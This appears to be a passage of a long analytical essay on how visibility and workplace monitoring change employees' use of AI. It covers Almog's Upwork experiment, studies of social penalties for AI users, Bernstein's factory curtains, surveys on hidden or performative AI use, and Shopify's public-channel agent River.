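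Almog found no sign that workers whose reliance was visible had become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. The recommendations they accepted were no more likely to be right than those the private group accepted, and their accuracy was lower when they kept their own answer. When he cancelled a random 14% of the private group's switches to the AI's answer, AI help added 20.4 correct answers per 100 images instead of 23.8. The actual gain for workers whose reliance was visible was 20.3, about what they would have achieved by rejecting the extra recommendations at random.

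Another possibility is that workers feared losing their jobs if heavy use showed that the AI could do the work without them. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026), a revised version of the paper, argues that this is unlikely because the company had fixed the share of second job offers at 30% in advance. Workers may still have worried about the longer term, but those in the private group had the same reason to worry, since the company could presumably record their choices too.

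The experiment does not rule out that workers disliked having someone see them change their minds. The specialist saw how often a worker had changed an answer, which can look indecisive whether the advice came from a machine or a colleague. Another group that received recommendations from a human expert would have shown how much of the effect is specific to AI.

### The fear of seeming unsure

After the task, Almog let workers choose one of three sentences for the public feedback on their Upwork profile, where future employers could read it. One praised their effort, one their skill and one their confidence in their own judgement. Workers in the two groups whose reliance on the AI was visible also learned that the feedback would state whether they had used it more or less than average.

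| Trait the worker wanted in the feedback | AI use not mentioned | AI use mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Skill | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement | 11.9% | 25.8% |

Effort remained the most popular choice, but the share choosing confidence more than doubled. Almog concludes that workers feared relying heavily on AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. When 283 workers later rated how important it was to signal each trait, confidence ranked last for work in general but first for work with AI.

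The choice of feedback probably exaggerates the fear, because the instructions reminded these workers that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers and suggested that the sentence could help. The reminder came after the images, so it cannot have caused the fall in switching. But a person who keeps changing answers would seem to lack confidence even without AI.

About 30% of the workers asked Almog to leave their AI use out of the feedback. He had promised to remove it for everyone if anyone objected, so no future employer saw it.

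### Why reassurance did not help

Almog expected workers to worry less if the specialist already thought well of them. A manager who has known an employee for years has better evidence of competence than a count of AI recommendations, and the message about candidates' good records was meant to imitate that situation. The message made no detectable difference. With it, reliance fell by 4.6 points and accuracy by 2.6. Without it, reliance fell by 4.0 points and accuracy by 2.8.

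Workers spent longer on the screen that contained the message, so they did not simply overlook it. Many later said that it had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they had used less AI in order to meet them. But the message was one sentence that praised every candidate equally, which is a poor substitute for years of working together. The result is therefore little evidence of how employees behave in front of a manager who knows their work well.

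Money is not the only motive either. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports a separate online experiment with the same task. People ignored AI advice when others could see their reliance on it, even though the observers' opinion did not affect their pay. Ignoring the advice reduced their chances of a bonus for accuracy.

### Three switches for one mistake

Almog also had 93 returning workers from the groups with visible reliance act as evaluators. They scored 20 profiles, each showing another worker's accuracy and reliance on AI. A higher score made a worker more likely to become the evaluator's partner, and evaluators earned more if their partner did well in the second job.

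Each percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and each percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three additional switches therefore lowered the score slightly more than one wrong answer did (1.08 points against 1). Reliance had a statistically significant effect on the score for 70 of the evaluators, and the effect was negative for 69 of them.

This isn't necessarily prejudice. If two workers both finish with 80% correct, the one who switched less often probably had more correct first answers. But the next session would provide the same AI help, so this worker wouldn't necessarily do better in it. The profiles also contained only two figures, which may have encouraged evaluators to weigh both.

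Almog's theoretical model shows how such a penalty should affect a worker's decision. Let p be the worker's confidence in the first answer, κ the chance that the AI is right, and λ the penalty for one switch, measured in correct answers. When the AI disagrees, a worker who wants the highest possible score should switch if:

- Reliance hidden: p ≤ κ
- Reliance visible: p ≤ κ − λ

With κ = 0.85 and λ = 0.36, the confidence above which a worker should keep their own answer drops from 85% to 49% when the evaluator can see their reliance on AI. Someone who is 60% sure that an image shows a bear should accept the AI's "dog" when reliance is hidden, but keep "bear" when it is visible.

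The workers seem to have overreacted even by this standard. With evaluators like these, cutting their reliance by 4.3 points would have raised their scores by about 1.5 points, but the lost accuracy would have lowered them by 2.7. On average, they would have scored higher by using the AI as much as the private group did. Either they expected a harsher evaluator, or they turned down the wrong recommendations, as the simulation with random cancellations suggests.

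### How colleagues judge people who use AI

Other experiments suggest the fear has a basis. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. Dolan's *People who use AI may pay a social price* (2025) describes the first, in which 497 people imagined completing a task at work with either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to say which tool they had used.

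In the second experiment, participants read about employees who got help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less independent than the others. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), a poster on the early results, explains that AI reduces the effort and ability a task requires, so observers are unsure how much credit the person deserves.

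The penalty depended on the evaluator and the task. In the third experiment, people playing hiring managers could earn more by choosing a better candidate. Those who never used AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the fourth, participants penalised AI users most when the job was manual, such as taking notes by hand. When the job was writing personalised emails, they considered AI users slightly more suitable than non-users.

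All these evaluators judged strangers from a short description. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker for someone already known as a hard worker.

*The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) found in 13 studies with 4,956 participants that people paid workers, including real gig workers, less if the workers had used AI.

In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would give up their own money to punish AI users. First, they paid workers to count emojis in five grids, with a bonus of 20p for each correct answer. Some workers could press a button to see a language model's answer. Then 491 people in Britain each received 40p, which they could keep or spend on destroying the bonuses of workers who had counted every grid correctly. Each penny they spent destroyed 5p of a worker's bonus.

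On average, participants destroyed 36% of the £1 bonus of workers who had used the model for all five grids. Participants paid about 7p to do this and gained nothing from it. The more grids a worker had solved with AI, the more money participants destroyed. But AI use doesn't account for the whole 36%, since people in similar games sometimes destroy a stranger's money for no apparent reason.

The researchers also compared AI use that participants could verify with use that workers reported themselves. Participants punished workers who said they had used no AI more than workers whose records showed none, presumably because they suspected that some were lying. They punished heavy users more when records showed the use than when workers reported it themselves. Verifiable records therefore help workers who don't use AI and hurt those who rely on it, which gives workers a reason to use less when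 someone can check.

### Evaluators who use AI themselves

The strongest contrary evidence comes from an earlier study of software engineers. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers who reviewed identical code rated its author 9% less competent if they believed the author had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

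Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, found no such penalty at Microsoft. In late 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. A short message with each piece said whether the author had used AI and whether they were a junior or a very senior engineer. The researchers varied both at random.

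The statement about AI made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author. The estimated effect on the author's perceived competence was −0.07 standard deviations, compared with −0.31 in the earlier study. The Microsoft result is precise enough to exclude an effect that large. Engineers did rate identical code as worse when they thought a junior colleague had written it.

The researchers did not highlight the statement about AI or check whether reviewers had noticed it, so some may have missed it. Reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on code labelled as AI-assisted, and in 7 of 236 on the rest. So at least some had read the label, but we don't know how many. If most missed it, we can learn little from the study about what reviewers think of colleagues who use AI.

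Butler and colleagues favour another explanation, based on the engineers' own use of AI. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the engineers used AI to write code. At the large Chinese technology company in the earlier study, only 41% had adopted it, and the penalty came almost entirely from those who had not (−0.46 standard deviations, compared with −0.02 among adopters). The hiring experiment by Reif and colleagues showed a similar pattern.

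Experience with AI doesn't always remove the penalty. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found in 13 experiments that people trusted others less after learning that they had used AI, and that trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the users admitted it. Reimann said in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that even frequent users of AI reacted this way. Almog's returning workers had all just used AI in the same job and still rated each other lower for using it. These studies measured different things. An engineer may consider a colleague competent and still trust their work less.

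The fear therefore seems justified where evaluators rarely use AI or think it unsuitable for the task, and much less so in a team where everyone uses it. The penalty will probably shrink as more evaluators use AI. But employees can go on hiding their AI use after their colleagues have stopped minding, because they never find out how others would have reacted.

### How much people use AI and what they use it for

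Almog's experiment is the clearest evidence so far that being watched can reduce AI use. This chilling effect is unusual because the workers gave up help that their employer had provided and wanted them to use well.

However, every worker had the same task with the same kind of images, and the AI gave its answer without being asked. The experiment measures how much people rely on AI when an evaluator can see them using it, not which tasks they choose to give it. Workers never had to decide whether to ask an embarrassing question, word it more vaguely or save it for a private account. The 14% fall is therefore not an estimate of d_s, the share of legitimate sensitive requests that leave a watched channel, and the experiment has no bearing on misuse.

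Almog argues that the effect is probably larger in ordinary jobs, where employers judge more than accuracy and employees can't be sure what counts. That is plausible, but a manager also has far more information than two percentages, so AI use may stand out less.

Employees who can choose their tasks may not reduce their total AI use. Someone whose manager can see their requests might still ask AI to tidy up a client email, which looks efficient, but look up a basic accounting term some other way. A count of AI use would not show this shift, even though help with the accounting term may have mattered most.

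## Employers who monitor how staff use AI

The freelancers in Almog's experiment worked for half an hour and knew exactly what the evaluator would see. Employees may work under the same managers for years, long enough to learn what those managers can see and how to keep the rest hidden. The most detailed evidence of this predates chatbots and comes from a phone factory.

### Curtains around a production line

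In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied the second-largest mobile phone factory in the world, a plant in southern China with 14,000 workers. Managers had a clear view across the factory floor, and coloured hats showed everyone's job. Bernstein first sent three Chinese-born students to work on the lines as ordinary recruits. Only three senior managers at the factory knew who they were.

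The students found that workers often had a faster way of doing a task, which they used only when managers weren't watching. One official procedure required workers to take each circuit board off its rack twice, first to attach a cover with a bar code and then to scan it. When no manager was watching, workers scanned the bar codes while the stickers were still on the roll, so they handled each board only once. Colleagues taught the students such tricks and warned them to stop whenever a manager came near. Output therefore fell while managers were watching, the opposite of what the popular story about the Hawthorne factory would predict.

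The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they were not protecting a bonus. They feared getting in trouble for not following the procedure, and if something went wrong, outsiders would blame the unofficial method. Explaining an improvement also took time, and managers wanted data that workers could have collected only by trying the new method, which would have meant openly breaking the rules.

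Some of the practices the workers hid were not clearly improvements. Some workers cut the fingertips off their protective gloves, and some production lines used extra people who left when an inspection was due. The workers said these practices caused no problems, but they had an interest in saying so.

For the experiment, Bernstein randomly chose two of about 16 production lines and had curtains hung around them for five months in 2009. He had planned to make the lines more visible, but changed his mind when one of the students overheard a worker wishing for curtains. Each line had a day crew and a night crew, so four crews worked behind curtains and 28 did not.

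| Defect-free units per hour | Before the curtains | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four crews with curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| 28 crews without curtains | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

The crews with curtains gained about 25 units an hour relative to the others, or 11.5%. When Bernstein allowed for lasting differences between lines, the estimate fell to between 15 and 17 units, or 7 to 8%, which is still a large gain for such a simple change. But only two lines had curtains, so a single good supervisor could have affected the result. The crews may also have worked harder because the curtains made them feel special. Bernstein argues against this on the grounds that the night shift believed the curtains were there for the day shift, but the crews swapped shifts about once a month, which weakens the argument.

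Workers gave three reasons for the gain, which they considered about equally important. They could fix temporary problems on the spot, try out ideas before having to defend them, and work without interruptions or the effort of hiding. In the first week they tried 16 changes. For example, workers who could not read English copied down on-screen error messages, and a supervisor had an engineer translate them. The workers could then fix some faults without waiting for help.

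The curtains hid how people worked but not how much they produced. Managers could still follow each line's output on their computers, and after about a month the company's analysts noticed the improvement and people went inside to see what had changed. Workers behind a curtain could also see each other's methods more easily than before, because nobody had to hide them. The experiment therefore supports privacy for a team from its managers, not privacy for each worker from everyone. (The next section covers AI agents that work in front of the whole team.)

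An employer could judge the finished work without reading the prompts staff gave the AI. This is harder in an office than in a factory. A factory manager can count working phones, but an office manager may need months to find out whether a contract or a marketing plan was any good, while a chat log is available immediately.

### Monitoring and performance in other workplaces

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 samples of workers. Electronic monitoring was almost unrelated to performance (a correlation of −0.01). Monitored workers were slightly less satisfied with their jobs (−0.10) and slightly more stressed (0.11). They also engaged in slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as working slowly or wasting the company's resources (0.09). A correlation of −0.10 means that monitoring accounts for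 about 1% of the variation in satisfaction between workers.

Another meta-analysis agrees that monitoring alone achieves little. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found no increase in performance where monitoring had no explicit purpose, and more positive attitudes among workers when it was open and less invasive. Daniel Ravid told Scientific American that "there's really very little evidence" that simply introducing monitoring raises productivity. König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, a review of the wider research, also describes the overall effect on performance as neutral. König worked on the first meta-analysis, however, so the review is not fully independent confirmation.

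Monitoring can have an average effect near zero while helping in some workplaces and hurting in others. *The Invisible Eye?* reports that employees handled calls better when monitored assessments were closer together. An assessor can hear the quality of a call directly, and the employee knows what a good call sounds like. The factory workers knew better methods than the ones their managers were checking for, so monitoring held them back. Using AI at work is probably more like the factory work, because many employees are still finding out what the tools are good for and few managers know the best method.

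### Monitored staff who break more rules

Employers also monitor staff to prevent misconduct, but *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) argues that monitoring can increase it. The researchers first surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. The survey cannot show whether the monitoring or the misconduct came first, since a company with a theft problem has more reason to install cameras.

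The researchers then ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half the group that they would work under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. Those told they were under surveillance were more likely to cheat. In questionnaires, they were also more likely to hold the person in charge of the surveillance responsible for their behaviour. Thiel and colleagues conclude that monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility for their own conduct. The effect was smaller when the researchers treated participants respectfully and paid them the promised reward. *Stripped of agency* (2023) is the journal version of this research.

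The result is surprising, and a short task for researchers is a poor test of how people behave in a job they could lose. The meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, but the correlation was small, which suggests that most monitored workers behave much like unmonitored ones. Thiel and colleagues also accept that monitoring can deter specific acts, such as theft by restaurant workers, when the employer responds quickly and staff know it will. Monitoring therefore seems more likely to prevent one clearly defined offence than to improve behaviour in general.

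How a manager uses the data may matter too. In *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust*, Thiel, McClean and colleagues (2024) found that employees performed worse and broke more rules when supervisors used monitoring to control them. They contrast this with using the data to help employees improve. But Siegel and colleagues found signs that feedback can worsen the effects of monitoring on stress and satisfaction, so staff may not welcome monitoring even when managers present it as feedback.

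### Prompts, flags and counts

How much an employer can see of what staff ask AI depends on the software. Some company chatbots let administrators read the full text of every chat. Security software can search prompts for sensitive material, such as customer records, and show the employer only the prompts it flags. A usage dashboard may show only how many prompts each person sent or how many days they were active. Each kind of monitoring gives employees a reason to change a different part of how they use AI.

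| What the employer sees | What an employee may worry about | Likely responses |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt in full | Looking ignorant; revealing personal problems or complaints | Vaguer questions, a personal account, or not asking |
| Only flagged prompts | Breaking a rule about data | Removing the data, rewording the prompt to avoid the flag, or a personal account |
| Only the amount of use | Using AI too little or too much for the manager's taste | Extra prompts for show, or less use than would be helpful |

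Counting how much staff use AI can reduce or increase their use. In Almog's experiment, it reduced use because workers thought heavy use would make them look unsure of themselves. The same count could increase use at a company whose managers complain that staff use AI too little.

Employers who read prompts and also reward high usage may encourage staff to pad their usage and hide their real questions. An employee could ask the company's chatbot to reword harmless emails, then use her own account to ask about a contract she doesn't understand. Her manager would see frequent, respectable use of AI but wouldn't learn where she needs help.

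### How many people hide their use of AI

The most widely quoted figure is that 57% of employees admit to concealing their AI use and passing off what the AI produces as their own work. It comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, as reported in the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

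The sample is unusually good for this subject. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, with at least 1,001 in each. They matched most national samples to the population by age, gender and region. KPMG helped pay for the study and advises companies on managing AI, so it benefits if executives worry about uncontrolled use. The university team says it carried out the research independently.

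The bigger problem is that it's unclear what the 57% measures, because 16% of the 32,352 working people surveyed were self-employed and another 7% owned a business with employees. Many of them have no boss to hide their use of AI from, although they could still hide it from customers.

Sources also describe the 57% figure differently. The university's wording suggests that people both hide their use and present the results as their own. HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* describes people who "were not transparent" about their use or avoided revealing it, and gives a figure of 51% for Australia. Someone who sends a client an email drafted by ChatGPT without mentioning it could fit this looser description, but few people would call that hiding. In a related chart on careless and inappropriate use, Gillespie and colleagues count people who answered "rarely". If the 57%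 follows the same rule, it includes people who only once failed to mention that they had used AI.

The survey makes it likely that concealment is common, but it doesn't show that more than half of employees regularly deceive their employers, or that monitoring is why employees hide their AI use. Only 40% of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so some may have kept quiet because they didn't know whether they were allowed to use it.

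Others may fear their manager's opinion. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. Supervisors trusted employees 68% of the time when the employees had not used AI, and 24% of the time when they had. They trusted AI users less even where the workplace encouraged AI. This result is much harsher than the one from Microsoft's engineers in the previous section, perhaps because the supervisors were judging the person without assessing the quality of the work.

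Tangermann also mentions a chief executive who banned staff from using AI to write internal messages after obviously generated ones flooded the company's Slack. A manager can enforce such a ban only against messages that sound artificial, and may be unable to tell whether employees have stopped using AI or are editing its text until it sounds like them.

By November 2026, the press was reporting that more workers were hiding their AI use. Cawley's *Workers are increasingly looking for ways to hide their AI usage* (2026) appeared three days before *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses* (2026), which links hiding AI use to younger workers' fear for their jobs. Showing that hiding is increasing would require asking comparable workers the same question at two different times. The number of workers who hide their AI use will also rise as more people use AI, even if the share of users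 who hide it stays the same.

The claim about younger workers fits one result from the Melbourne survey. About 65% of employees under 35 reported careless or inappropriate use, compared with roughly half or fewer of older employees, even after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. But this measure includes trusting AI's answers without checking them, which has nothing to do with hiding from a boss.

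### Using AI for show

Some workers show off their AI use to their bosses instead of hiding it. Hale (2026) reports in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that they do this even when AI slows them down, and that they lie about how much it has helped them. The article appeared on 9 November 2026, the day before Cawley's article on hiding, on the same website. A month earlier, Cawley (2026) reported in *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss* that most developers feared losing their jobs if they did not use AI.

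Both kinds of report can be true of the same employee, who might let AI write a document and keep quiet about it, then run a pointless prompt because the boss wants to see more AI use. Whether employees hide their AI use or show it off probably depends on the task and on what their manager has praised or criticised.

Survey wording matters as much here as it does for concealment. Someone who followed a sensible instruction and found the tool useful would answer yes to "Have you ever used AI because your manager wanted you to?" A stricter question would be how often, in the past week, someone had used AI mainly so that a manager would notice, for a task they could have done faster without it. Even then, people may be wrong about which way is faster. A company that sells software for measuring AI use would also have a reason to publish a high figure, since a high figure suggests that simple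 counts of use are not enough.

Employees also try to look busy for their bosses without using AI. According to TechRadar's *Working hard or hardly working?*, published in August 2026, 52% of workers had replied to messages or emails simply to prove they were working. Some of the AI use meant to look productive may have replaced other busywork, in which case it wastes less time than it seems to.

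Workers at the phone factory made up some of the figures that managers watched. Each line had a whiteboard comparing its hourly output with the target, and the figures on one line were always perfect. A student noticed that the man responsible wrote down 240 units every hour without looking at the real count. He explained that managers would come over and complain if the figures differed from the target, and that the line always made enough by the end of the day. Even after Bernstein's curtains went up, the crews moved the whiteboards outside the curtain, kept writing smooth figures on them, and put the true numbers on screens inside, where they needed them.

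A count of prompts is even easier to inflate, because the prompts don't have to produce anything useful. An employee can ask a chatbot to summarise a document that nobody will read, or have an agent redo a task several times. Ranking staff by AI use would strengthen the incentive to inflate the count. People can stop once they reach a fixed target, but in a ranking each person's extra prompts push someone else down. A ranking would also place an employee who solves a problem with one good question below a colleague who needed 30 attempts.

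Many managers cannot tell what AI use achieves. Larridin's *State of Enterprise AI Report for Q1 2026* (2026) surveyed 364 leaders of large companies, who were very confident in their oversight of AI but admitted that they could not connect its use to results. Larridin sells tools for measuring AI use, so it benefits from this finding. The finding is still plausible, because employers can count AI use from the first day, while a benefit may take months to appear and have several causes.

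In *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (2026), Cawley reports Anthropic as saying that leaders can make workers feel watched just by pushing AI. Anthropic earns more when companies use more AI, so it has little reason to exaggerate this. The Melbourne survey found that half of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use AI. Some of them may use it more for that reason alone, whether or not anyone tracks their use.

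To find out how much AI use is for show, a company could hide individual usage counts from managers for a random half of its teams and tell those teams it has done so. If their AI use fell but the quality and quantity of their work stayed the same, the prompts they stopped sending were probably for show. If their work also got worse, the counts had been encouraging people to use AI where it helped.

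### Which tasks move to personal accounts

Gillespie and colleagues found that most employees who use AI at work choose free public tools such as ChatGPT over ones their employer provides. Monitoring may have little to do with this apparent large-scale shift away from employers' tools, since some employers provided no tool and some employees already had an account they liked. The survey took place in the winter of 2024 to 2025, and more companies have probably bought AI tools since then.

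No study has followed the same employees across company and personal accounts, so it is partly guesswork which tasks they move to personal ones. Questions that reveal a weakness are the most likely to move. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Workers are worried AI will expose they don't know how* reported that 69% of surveyed adults worried that AI would highlight the parts of their role they did not understand. If prompts are visible, an employee's questions could reveal those gaps. The Korean team leader who deleted her chats feared a similar judgement from colleagues.

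Employees may also avoid using a monitored AI for personal matters, such as asking for a pay rise, applying for another job or explaining a medical condition to the personnel department. These requests are legitimate, and the employer has no obvious need to see them. An employee who has a private account loses little by moving them there.

People may also hide methods that work. Cawley (2026), in *Are your co-workers hiding their AI skills from you*, reports that some workers keep their prompting methods private to protect their advantage over colleagues. The result would be the same as in the phone factory, where the suggestion boxes stayed empty, but the motive is different. The factory workers taught their tricks to new colleagues and hid them only from managers. Preventing managers from seeing prompts would not help a company whose employees hide them from each other. The company would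 need to reward sharing, for instance by crediting people when others use their methods.

When monitoring pushes staff to use personal AI accounts, it harms the employer most if they share company documents there. Suppose a junior accountant doesn't understand a client's balance sheet and is embarrassed to ask about it where a manager might read the question. If she uses her personal account instead, she has to paste in the balance sheet to get a useful answer. Monitoring can therefore lead her to leak a document she would otherwise have had no reason to share.

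### Whether monitoring catches leaks

Almost half of the employees in the Melbourne survey admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policies, including uploading sensitive company information to public tools. Yet only 40% had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Some people may have meant older confidentiality rules, or the two figures may cover different groups. Either way, the answers suggest that such uploads are common.

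Training doesn't seem to be enough to prevent careless or inappropriate use of AI. Employees with AI training reported more of it than those without (63% against 46%), even after the researchers allowed for how often employees used AI. Trained employees were also more likely to check AI's answers critically. People who know a tool well may trust their own judgement over the rules, or may be better at recognising when they have broken one.

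Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) is based on records of how companies' staff used AI in 2025, so it doesn't depend on what people admit. It reports that unapproved use was growing and that companies applied their controls inconsistently. Cyberhaven sells software that protects company data, so a worrying report helps its sales. The report probably also misses some AI use, because software on a company's computers cannot detect an employee photographing a document and sending it to a chatbot from a personal phone.

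Confidential material is safer in the company's own chatbot than in an employee's free account, because the employer can agree with the chatbot's provider on how the provider may store and use what staff type. The employer has no such agreement for free accounts. If it closely monitors only its own tool, it gives staff a reason to put confidential material into those accounts instead.

The resulting figures could be misleading. Suppose that staff paste confidential data into chatbots 100 times a month, 80 times in the company's tool and 20 times in personal accounts. Software detects 90% of the cases in the company's tool, so the security team counts 72. The company then announces that managers will read all prompts, and half of the 80 cases move to personal accounts. The team now counts 36, although staff still paste confidential data 100 times a month.

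| Invented example: cases per month | Before the announcement | After |
|---|---|---|
| Company's tool | 80 | 40 |
| Personal accounts | 20 | 60 |
| Cases the security team counts | 72 | 36 |

The security team's count of cases would halve, while the number in personal accounts would triple. If people had instead removed the confidential data or given up in some of the 40 cases that moved to personal accounts, the announcement would have done some good, but the security team's count would be the same.

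A company can partly measure whether monitoring makes staff more careful or drives them to public chatbots. Its network records show how often work computers connect to those chatbots, and it could survey staff anonymously about using them on their phones. It could tell a random half of its teams that managers may read every prompt, and the other half that only the security team will see prompts, and only those its software flags. If visits to public chatbots rose more in the first group, the prospect of managers reading every prompt would be driving people away from the company's tool. A fall in confidential uploads across both the company's tool and public ones would suggest that people had become more careful.

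Until somebody runs such a test, the research on watched workers favours the narrower kind of monitoring. Software that blocks a customer list as an employee pastes it responds immediately to one clearly defined act, much like the monitoring that deterred theft in restaurants. It also helps people who are inattentive, as many of the WildChat users who typed in names and passport numbers seem to have been. It does little against an employee who intends to steal the list and can photograph it with a phone, but a manager reading that employee's prompts would not stop the theft either.

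## Agents that work only where others can watch

When employers monitor AI use, usually only a few managers or security staff can see what people ask. Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online shops, lets its entire workforce see what employees ask its AI tool, River. River works only in public channels on the company's Slack. If an employee sends it a direct message, it declines and suggests opening a public channel.

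River is an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It can read code, run tests, search the company's data and propose changes to the company's software. When someone asks a chatbot a question in an open channel, colleagues see the question and the answer. With River, they can also see what it finds as it works and read the code it proposes. Even a sensible request can therefore embarrass the person who made it if the work goes badly, though colleagues can also step in.

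### How a request to River runs

Shopify's engineering post *Under the River* describes what happens when a request goes well:

1. An employee mentions River in a public channel and asks a question.
2. River reads files, runs queries and posts its partial findings.
3. A colleague who comes across the thread, or whom someone has alerted, adds a constraint or suggests a different approach.
4. River takes the comment into account and continues.
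5. The thread stays searchable, so the next person with a similar problem can start from it.

The post does not say how often colleagues join in. They may have little time to, because half of River's sessions last 19 minutes or less. Someone in a meeting might not see the thread until River has finished, but staff still review its code before it becomes part of Shopify's software.

Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, gave staff usage figures in May 2026, and the engineers have published newer ones. In *Learning on the Shop floor*, Lütke (2026) calls the restriction to public channels a constraint that became a feature.

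| Shopify's own figures | Lütke, May 2026 | Engineering post |
|---|---|---|
| People, in 30 days | 5,938 | More than 7,000 |
| Slack channels, in 30 days | 4,450 | 5,170 |
| Sessions, in 30 days | Not given | 59,918 |
| Code changes | 1,870 proposed in one week | 3,536 accepted in 30 days |

Port's *Inside the Software Factory* says Shopify had about 7,600 employees at the end of 2025. If the number was roughly the same in May, nearly four in five employees used River within a month, so the lack of privacy did not stop most of them from using it. The later figure of 7,000 covers everyone whose work River touched, which may include people who only commented in someone else's thread.

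The figures for code are hard to reconcile. Lütke also says that staff were accepting 77% of River's proposed changes. At 1,870 proposals a week, that would be about 6,200 accepted changes in 30 days, not 3,536. Lütke may have picked an unusually busy week, or the two posts may count River's contributions differently.

One change was accepted for every 17 sessions, which suggests that in most sessions the agent answered questions, searched data or produced nothing useful. People therefore have many chances to reveal what they do not know.

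An open channel does not always have an audience. Lütke works with River in a channel named after him, where more than 100 people comment and help, and many employees have copied the idea. A junior employee's channel may have no regular readers. Channels averaged fewer than 12 sessions a month. Colleagues can find those sessions by searching, but as with most public questions to Grok, few people may ever read them.

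### Learning from colleagues' requests

Lütke defends the rule mainly by arguing that staff learn by watching each other use AI. He describes a support engineer who saw a colleague in another channel get River to find the right log entries, and did the same the next day. Before making their first request, new employees read old threads to see how experienced colleagues word theirs. The Korean account sharer who began specifying exact lengths after reading a co-user's prompts learned the same way. Willison (2026) compares River with the early days of the image generator Midjourney, when people made pictures in public channels on the chat service Discord and picked up tricks from each other's prompts.

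Lütke reports that staff accepted 77% of River's code changes, up from 36% two months earlier, although Shopify had not changed the underlying model. He attributes the rise to employees who watched River get stuck and wrote down the information it was missing.

That may be part of the explanation, but River had recently launched, and new tools often improve quickly as their makers fix obvious faults. Employees may also have learned to give River easier tasks, or reviewers may have become less strict. Even accepted code can cause problems later. Shopify's chief technology officer, Mikhail Parakhin, says in Latent Space's *Shopify’s AI Phase Transition* that a good model now writes code with fewer bugs than the average person, but writes so much of it that more bugs can still reach the live product.

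Much of the improvement might also have been possible without public channels. Shopify's engineers improve River's instructions by looking for patterns in its threads, and a small team with access to private chats could do the same. Only learning between colleagues requires them to see each other's requests, and Lütke offers plausible anecdotes of such learning rather than measurements.

### What employees might not ask River

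Lütke concedes that "asking for help feels different when the whole company can see the question". A new employee who reads old threads before asking anything may be learning, nervous or both. Lütke jokes that people in his channel remind him how rusty he is, but a founder risks much less by looking rusty than someone in their first month does.

Employees at Shopify probably have little reason to hide that they use AI, unlike the freelancers who feared that relying on it would make them look unsure of themselves. Shopify announced in a 2025 memo that it would add questions about AI use to performance reviews, so some employees may use River in public partly to show that they use AI. They could still be embarrassed to ask a question that reveals they do not understand their own team's code.

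Other requests are unsuitable for a public channel, however confident the employee is. A manager cannot compare salaries or draft a warning to an employee where the whole company can read it. The results can be as sensitive as the request, since River can search the company's data and posts what it finds in the thread. If an engineer asks River to investigate an unfixed security flaw, the thread may show thousands of people how to exploit it. Neither Lütke nor the engineering post mentions an exception for such cases.

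Half-formed ideas are also harder to explore in public. Someone who asks River how much work it would take to shut down a product could alarm the people who build it, even if the idea goes no further. In private, the same person could find out within minutes that the idea was impractical and drop it.

The rule might also discourage misuse. An employee tempted to look up a former partner's purchases, for instance, would have to make the request in front of colleagues. Neither post gives figures on improper requests, so we don't know whether River received any before or after colleagues began noticing each other's threads.

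### Private tools at the same company

Shopify also gives staff AI tools that colleagues cannot watch. The 2025 memo lists an internal chatbot and several coding tools, including Claude Code and Cursor. Bessemer Venture Partners' *Shopify’s strategy for AI-first engineering* (2026) lists the chatbot LibreChat among the tools for non-engineering staff. Parakhin said in April 2026 that employees could use any tool for their work and that the company paid for practically unlimited use.

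People can therefore easily take their requests to another tool. A newcomer can put a basic question to Claude Code, and a manager can take a personnel matter to the internal chatbot. Of the legitimate requests that people stop making where others can watch, the share they make elsewhere (r_s in the first section) is probably high. The employer loses less than it would if staff turned to their personal accounts, because it still chooses and pays for the tools.

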